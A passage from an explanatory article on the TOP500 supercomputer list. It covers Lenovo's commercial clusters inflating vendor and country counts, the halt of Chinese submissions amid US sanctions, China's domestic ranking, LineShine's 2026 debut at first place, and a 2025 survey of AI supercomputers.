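ServeTheHome made exceptions for an Amazon cluster in the United States, because customers could rent it for calculations, and for two Inspur systems, because they had Nvidia GPUs. It also left 100-gigabit Ethernet out of its suspicious group, since HPC manufacturers were beginning to use such networks. Signs like these go out of date. For example, a search for slow Ethernet would miss at least four Lenovo clusters that TOP500 still listed in a row in June 2026 at an unnamed American "Software Company",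 each with 84,096 cores, 100-gigabit Ethernet and a score of 3.13 petaflop/s.

### Replies from vendors and organisers

Lenovo's defenders could point out that it had apparently broken no rules and that American vendors had submitted such clusters before it. Trader thought that Lenovo had "mastered" the practice but not invented it. The Next Platform blamed the organisers as well as the vendors, and argued that owners should have to show that their machines did real HPC before entering them on the list.

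China's lead may also have reflected a greater willingness to submit systems. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, pointed out in *Top500: Change or no change?* (2017) that a large Linpack run takes computing time and patience, and that companies often don't bother. Chinese owners might have wanted, or been encouraged, to submit their commercial systems when owners elsewhere did not. EPCC saw "nothing untoward about this". This explanation fits the evidence better than The Next Platform's description of a geopolitical campaign to dominate the list. Vendors had a commercial motive, and Lenovo's entries also raised the American count.

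Scott Tease, who ran Lenovo's HPC business, described that motive in November 2018, telling The Next Platform that many research centres ask about a bidder's TOP500 record even if they think little of Linpack. A few months earlier, in WRAL TechWire's *Made in USA Lenovo's top supercomputer status built with strong RTP connections* (2018), he had said that fewer than ten of Lenovo's listings came from IBM and that Lenovo had "organically won and installed" the other 100 or more. This did not answer the critics, who accepted that Lenovo had sold the servers but doubted that the customers used them as supercomputers. Tease also did not address the duplicate entries.

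Lenovo's other defence, that it also built large research machines, was accurate. *Lenovo ‘largest supplier’ of components to world’s fastest supercomputers* (Edwards, 2018) lists customers such as the Italian computing centre Cineca, the Leibniz centre in Munich and Peking University. SuperMUC-NG, which Lenovo built for the Munich centre, entered the list in eighth place in November 2018. Lenovo's 140 systems on that list totalled 234 petaflop/s, more than the 193 of the American supercomputer maker Cray, according to The Next Platform. TOP500's *MareNostrum* describes a 6.47-petaflop/s Lenovo system, installed in Barcelona in 2017, that still ranked 233rd in November 2025. Lenovo was thus a major HPC supplier, but its claim to be the largest depended on its commercial clusters.

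The Chinese vendors and the list's founders said little in public about the clusters. When Xinhua asked in 2016 whether China was a supercomputing power, Cao Zhennan of Sugon replied that it would never become one without mastering processor technology. Horst Simon, a co-author of the TOP500, said that China was already a serious challenger to the United States, citing its long-term investment and the scientific programs running on TaihuLight. He did not mention the number of Chinese systems on the list.

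In June 2018, Simon also led a conference panel, which Trader reported on, about what the TOP500 should change. The panellists discussed the benchmark, not the eligibility of commercial clusters. Steve Scott, Cray's chief technology officer, said that changing the metric would more or less invalidate the historical record, and suggested adding other benchmarks instead. One such benchmark, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients), already existed. It puts more stress on memory and the network than Linpack does, and the organisers publish its results alongside the main list, but submitting a result is voluntary and few owners do. EPCC admitted that its machine was still the fastest in Britain on HPCG mainly because so few others had submitted results. A missing HPCG score therefore does not prove that a system is a commercial cluster.

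The organisers' one change, a rule that configurations must stay frozen, did nothing to keep commercial clusters out. Trader suspected that the HPC community had long tolerated a certain number of these entries and that Lenovo's 117 systems might have exceeded that number, but she could not tell whether the organisers would act. They have not since required entrants to do scientific work.

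## Computers missing from the list

After 2020, China's national supercomputing centres withheld their fastest machines from the TOP500, and server vendors stopped submitting new clusters used by Chinese internet and telecom companies. The missing national machines mainly lowered China's share of the list's total performance, while the missing commercial clusters mainly lowered the number of Chinese systems on it.

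### When the Chinese entries stopped

Published dates for the halt differ by up to six years. insideHPC puts it in 2017, Tom's Hardware around 2021, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) in 2022, and a Reuters report in The Standard (2026) in 2023.

The earliest date is wrong for the list as a whole, because China's system count peaked in 2018 and 2019. insideHPC may have been referring to the last year a Chinese machine held first place.

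Tom's Hardware was referring only to China's fastest systems, and the 2021 date fits those. China is believed to have had its first exascale machine, OceanLight, running that year and a second, Tianhe-3, soon afterwards. Researchers described work on both in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for HPC applications, but neither machine has ever been on the list. According to Data Center Dynamics, David Kahaner, director of the Asian Technology Information Program, estimates that OceanLight sustains 1.05 exaflop/s and Tianhe-3 sustains 1.3. If he is right, the two together are about four times as fast as all 212 Chinese systems on the November 2020 list combined, though entering them would have raised China's count by only two.

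New commercial clusters continued to appear on the list for longer. In June 2022 ServeTheHome found 11 new Lenovo systems with 100-gigabit Ethernet and wrote that such systems were "usually Chinese hyper-scale clusters". China had 173 systems on that list, the same number as six months before, although 39 new systems had replaced 39 old ones. Some of the old systems were almost certainly Chinese, so new Chinese systems must have taken their place.

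A Lenovo cluster at "Service Provider NE" in China entered the TOP500 in 260th place in November 2022 and was still on the list three years later, in 481st. TOP500 lists it as installed in 2022, with 144,000 cores, 10-gigabit Ethernet and a score of 2.63 petaflop/s. ServeTheHome's *Top500 November 2022 Our New Systems Analysis* (2022) counted 24 Lenovo Ethernet clusters at software companies and service providers among the 41 new systems, but noted that very few of the new systems were Chinese.

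TechSpot reported a single Chinese addition in June 2023, while DIGITIMES, citing the TOP500 organisation, reported none in either June 2023 or November 2024. TechSpot's count is consistent with Reuters, which described China's June 2026 entry as its first in three years. The vendors' entries therefore dwindled during 2022 and ended by mid-2023, at least a year after the first known exascale machine failed to appear on the list.

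### What people have said about the centres

In June 2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the work said that the country's supercomputing research institutions had "halted indefinitely" their reporting to the TOP500. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* does not name the scientist, who blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. By then the US government had put at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organisations on its export blacklist.

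Jack Dongarra has given a similar explanation. After attending a workshop in Beijing in 2023, he said that Chinese scientists seemed proud of their machines and that up to three of these might already be exascale. Ling reports in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that Dongarra speculated that holding first place might provoke Washington into restricting technology exports further. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit to the list.

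That would imply an order from above, at least for some machines. But in 2022 Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College who studies China's technology industry, told the South China Morning Post (*No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*) that it was unclear whether any general order existed, because some universities were still submitting data. Her observation and Dongarra's could both be right if the ban covered only the most sensitive centres.

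The fear of sanctions had a basis. Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to organisations on the US government's Entity List. The United States added Sugon in 2019, seven supercomputing organisations in 2021 and Inspur in 2023. Pilz and colleagues note that announcements of Chinese supercomputers had often preceded such listings, and that the US government was concerned about military use. A national centre that published a record score could expect US scrutiny, and the Wuxi centre that runs TaihuLight was among those listed.

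### Why the vendors stopped

None of this testimony is about commercial clusters. The unnamed scientist was talking about research institutions, and Dongarra was talking about exascale machines. Lenovo, Inspur and Sugon do not seem to have explained publicly why they stopped entering systems in China. Pilz and colleagues presume that all Chinese owners had the same motive, avoiding scrutiny and sanctions, but for the vendors this is an inference from what the centres did.

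The Entity List alone does not explain the timing. In November 2019, a few months after Sugon was added to the Entity List, TOP500 credited it with 71 systems, up from 63 in June, and it ranked second among all vendors. Running Linpack on servers that a customer already owns requires no new imports, so a listed company could keep submitting results. Inspur was not added until 2023, when hardly any Chinese systems were still joining the TOP500. Lenovo does not appear as a listed company in any of these accounts.

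Lenovo also still wanted places on the list. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) found that 19 of the 44 new systems were Lenovo clusters at a single "Software Company" site, which raised the American count. Lenovo had apparently divided one large installation into 19 entries. In the same half-year, China added one system at most. Something specific to China must have changed, whether an instruction, the customers' caution or their plans for new equipment.

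Caution is the most plausible of these explanations. The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, just as the last few commercial clusters were joining the list, and Pilz and colleagues think that Chinese companies may have become more secretive as a result, especially those with smuggled chips. But the typical commercial cluster used ordinary Intel processors that Lenovo could buy legally, and its owner was already anonymous, so the company had less to hide than a national centre. It also had little to gain from being on the list, so even a slight worry might have led it to refuse a vendor's request.

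### China's own Top 100

Commercial machines remained on China's domestic ranking. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* (2023) attributes 43 of the 2023 entries to Lenovo and 24 to Inspur. About 72% of the entries were anonymous. The list included machines dating back to 2010, so some of these clusters were probably old TOP500 entries, but 21 of the fastest 50 dated from 2021 or later.

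Some of the newer commercial machines were large, but the TOP500 does not list them. Data Center Dynamics reports that network companies hosted the systems in second, third and fifth place, which scored 208, 125 and 87 petaflop/s. Their total of 420 petaflop/s is about three-quarters of the combined score of all 212 Chinese systems on the TOP500 in November 2020. Tom's Hardware describes the three as combinations of processors and GPUs, which makes them very different from the racks of plain web servers their owners had used earlier.

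The fastest machine on the domestic list, at an unnamed supercomputing centre, scored 487.94 petaflop/s, which would have placed it fourth on the November 2023 TOP500. It has 15,974,400 cores, exactly one and a half times TaihuLight's 10,649,600, so it is more likely a newer machine of the same Chinese Sunway family than one using restricted American GPUs, as Tom's Hardware guessed it was.

These scores deserve some suspicion, for the same reason as the round Lenovo results of 2016. The list gives the following figures for its four anonymous leaders:

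| Place | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rpeak (petaflop/s) | Rmax as a share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487.94 | 620 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 208.26 | 390 | 53.4% |
| 3 | 125.04 | 240 | 52.1% |
| 5 | 87.04 | 160 | 54.4% |

Every Rmax here equals a round peak multiplied by a percentage with no more than one decimal place. Measured results would fit this pattern on all four machines by chance about once in 900,000 cases. Like the Lenovo results, these scores are probably estimates, though they may still be roughly right.

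No exascale machine appeared on China's domestic list in 2023 or 2024, so the centres withheld OceanLight and Tianhe-3 from that list as well. The 2024 edition had almost nothing new. Data Center Dynamics reports no additions, but insideHPC reports two and gives their places, 13th and 57th, so its account is more credible. The faster one had a peak of 7.9 petaflop/s. With so few additions, the domestic list is a poor guide to what Chinese companies have installed since 2023.

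### A partial return in 2026

China returned to the TOP500 in June 2026 with the fastest machine on the list, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. It achieved 2.198 exaflop/s on the Linpack benchmark, or 80% of its theoretical peak. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a system with 13.8 million cores in Chinese-designed 304-core processors, linked by a Chinese interconnect, with no GPUs or other accelerators. The system draws about 42 megawatts. It also ranked first on the companion benchmark HPCG, so its high performance is not limited to Linpack.

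LineShine kept its lead in November. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, puts the combined performance of all 500 systems at 19.57 exaflop/s. LineShine supplies about 11% of that and is one of China's 18 entries.

Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by the decision to submit the score, though not by the score itself. The most likely reason for submitting it is that the machine contains no American chips. Its builders could not get American GPUs, so a high score shows what China can do without them, and the US government has fewer supplies left to cut off. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation saw the submission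 as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Neither man had inside knowledge of the decision. Domestic chips cannot be the whole explanation, because OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remain off the list, and OceanLight at least succeeds a machine with Chinese processors.

One commercial system, CTyun HPC, followed in November. It belongs to China Telecom's cloud business and combines processors from Hygon with accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese chip companies. 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算* reports that it was China's only new entry and that 14 of the systems that had just dropped off the list were Chinese. CTyun HPC differs from the clusters of 2016 to 2020 in its stated purpose as well as its chips. China Telecom presents it as a cloud service for high-performance computing, so customers can presumably rent it for simulations. Even ServeTheHome, a strict critic, had accepted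 an Amazon cluster on those grounds.

### American cloud companies

The largest gap in the American record exists because most of the big cloud companies have never entered the list. A Linpack run takes time, and according to Pilz and colleagues, the companies prefer not to let competitors know how many systems they have or how large they are. They can also get publicity through a blog post instead. Microsoft, an exception, entered its Eagle system, which reached 561 petaflop/s and was still in seventh place in June 2026.

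In 2017 The Next Platform argued that American cloud firms could have filled the whole list if they had wanted to. Its example was 532 clusters of 15 petaflop/s each, which would total about 8 exaflop/s, more than nine times the combined performance of the November 2017 list. The article gives a different total, which does not follow from its own figures.

The argument holds despite the error. Each imagined cluster would have been 27 times as fast as the entry threshold. Even if 15 petaflop/s was a theoretical peak, and the clusters reached only 60% of it over Ethernet, together they would have supplied 4.8 exaflop/s and left room for only a handful of other machines. The calculation cannot show how many such clusters the companies could have assembled and tested at once, since that figure depends on outsiders' estimates of their servers.

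By 2023 a company no longer needed a large number of servers to qualify. ServeTheHome estimated that six to eight of Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 servers were enough for a place, and that 128 of them had secured 14th. Nvidia was selling every H100 it could make, yet only four new systems that June contained them. Any of dozens of AI companies could have displaced a Lenovo web cluster, but none did. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) concluded that the buyers did not care about the list.

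When LineShine took first place, Goodrich told Reuters that it "would not crack the top five" if the cloud companies submitted their systems. A rough estimate supports him for at least one machine. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 Nvidia chips in March 2025, mostly H100s, which Eagle also uses. It is about 14 times as fast as Eagle in 8-bit arithmetic. If its Linpack score were also 14 times Eagle's, it would be nearly 8 exaflop/s, and Colossus would still beat LineShine if network losses halved that score. It is harder to say whether four more machines would beat LineShine, because much of the extra speed of newer AI chips is in low-precision arithmetic, which Linpack does not measure.

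### The 2025 survey of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues tried to fill this gap without relying on submissions. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus with chips suited to training AI models and at least 1% of the performance of the fastest such system at the time. They ran automated Google searches for each 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025 and used a language model to extract the names and chip counts of machines from the results. The searches covered more than 20,000 web pages and produced about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They added TOP500 entries with GPUs, Epoch AI's records of AI models and the findings of two Chinese-language analysts. They then removed planned, doubtful, duplicate and undersized systems, which reduced the list from 825 entries to 470.

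In the resulting data, companies owned about 80% of total performance in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The United States had about 75% and China about 15%. These country shares are based on where the machines are located. Many of the machines are for rent, so their users may be elsewhere.

By its own estimate, the survey found only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage was very uneven, with 43% of Meta's chips included and none of Apple's. The survey also found none of the estimated one million H20s, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. An H20 has about a seventh of an H100's raw speed, so a million of them would equal about 140,000 H100s, more than the 110,000 H100-equivalents the survey recorded for all of China. The survey does not necessarily understate China's share, because most American chips are missing too, and a comparison with a market-research estimate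 suggested similar coverage of both countries.

The sample is so small that a single machine can noticeably change the shares. Colossus alone was slightly faster than all the recorded Chinese systems together. Without it, the American share would fall to about 70% and China's would rise to about 19%. The American lead is too large to be an accident of sampling, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Epoch AI, which hosted the dataset, has since replaced it with a database of individual data centres. A later Epoch AI estimate, which 翁 reports, gave five American cloud companies about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That estimate counts capacity by owner, not location, but it also suggests an American lead.

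It is tempting to add the survey's totals to the TOP500's and arrive at each country's computing power. The sum would be meaningless. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and which AI chips process many times faster. No fixed exchange rate converts one into the other, because the ratio depends on the chip:

| System | Linpack score (exaflop/s) | 8-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Ratio |
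|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 0.56 | 29 | 52 |
| Fugaku | 0.44 | 4.3 | 10 |

Eagle is only a little faster than Japan's Fugaku on Linpack but nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, because Fugaku has no GPUs. LineShine also has no GPUs and is limited in the same way. It placed fourth on HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack that allows lower precision for most of the work, with 7.92 exaflop/s. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine had displaced, reached 16.7 exaflop/s.

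The gap between countries in the survey depends on the precision used. The recorded American systems are about five times as fast as the Chinese ones at 16 bits, and nearly eight times as fast when the survey counts each chip at the lowest precision it supports. The survey's figures are also theoretical peaks, whereas an Rmax is supposed to come from a benchmark run. Some of the survey's machines are already on the TOP500, so a combined total would count them twice.
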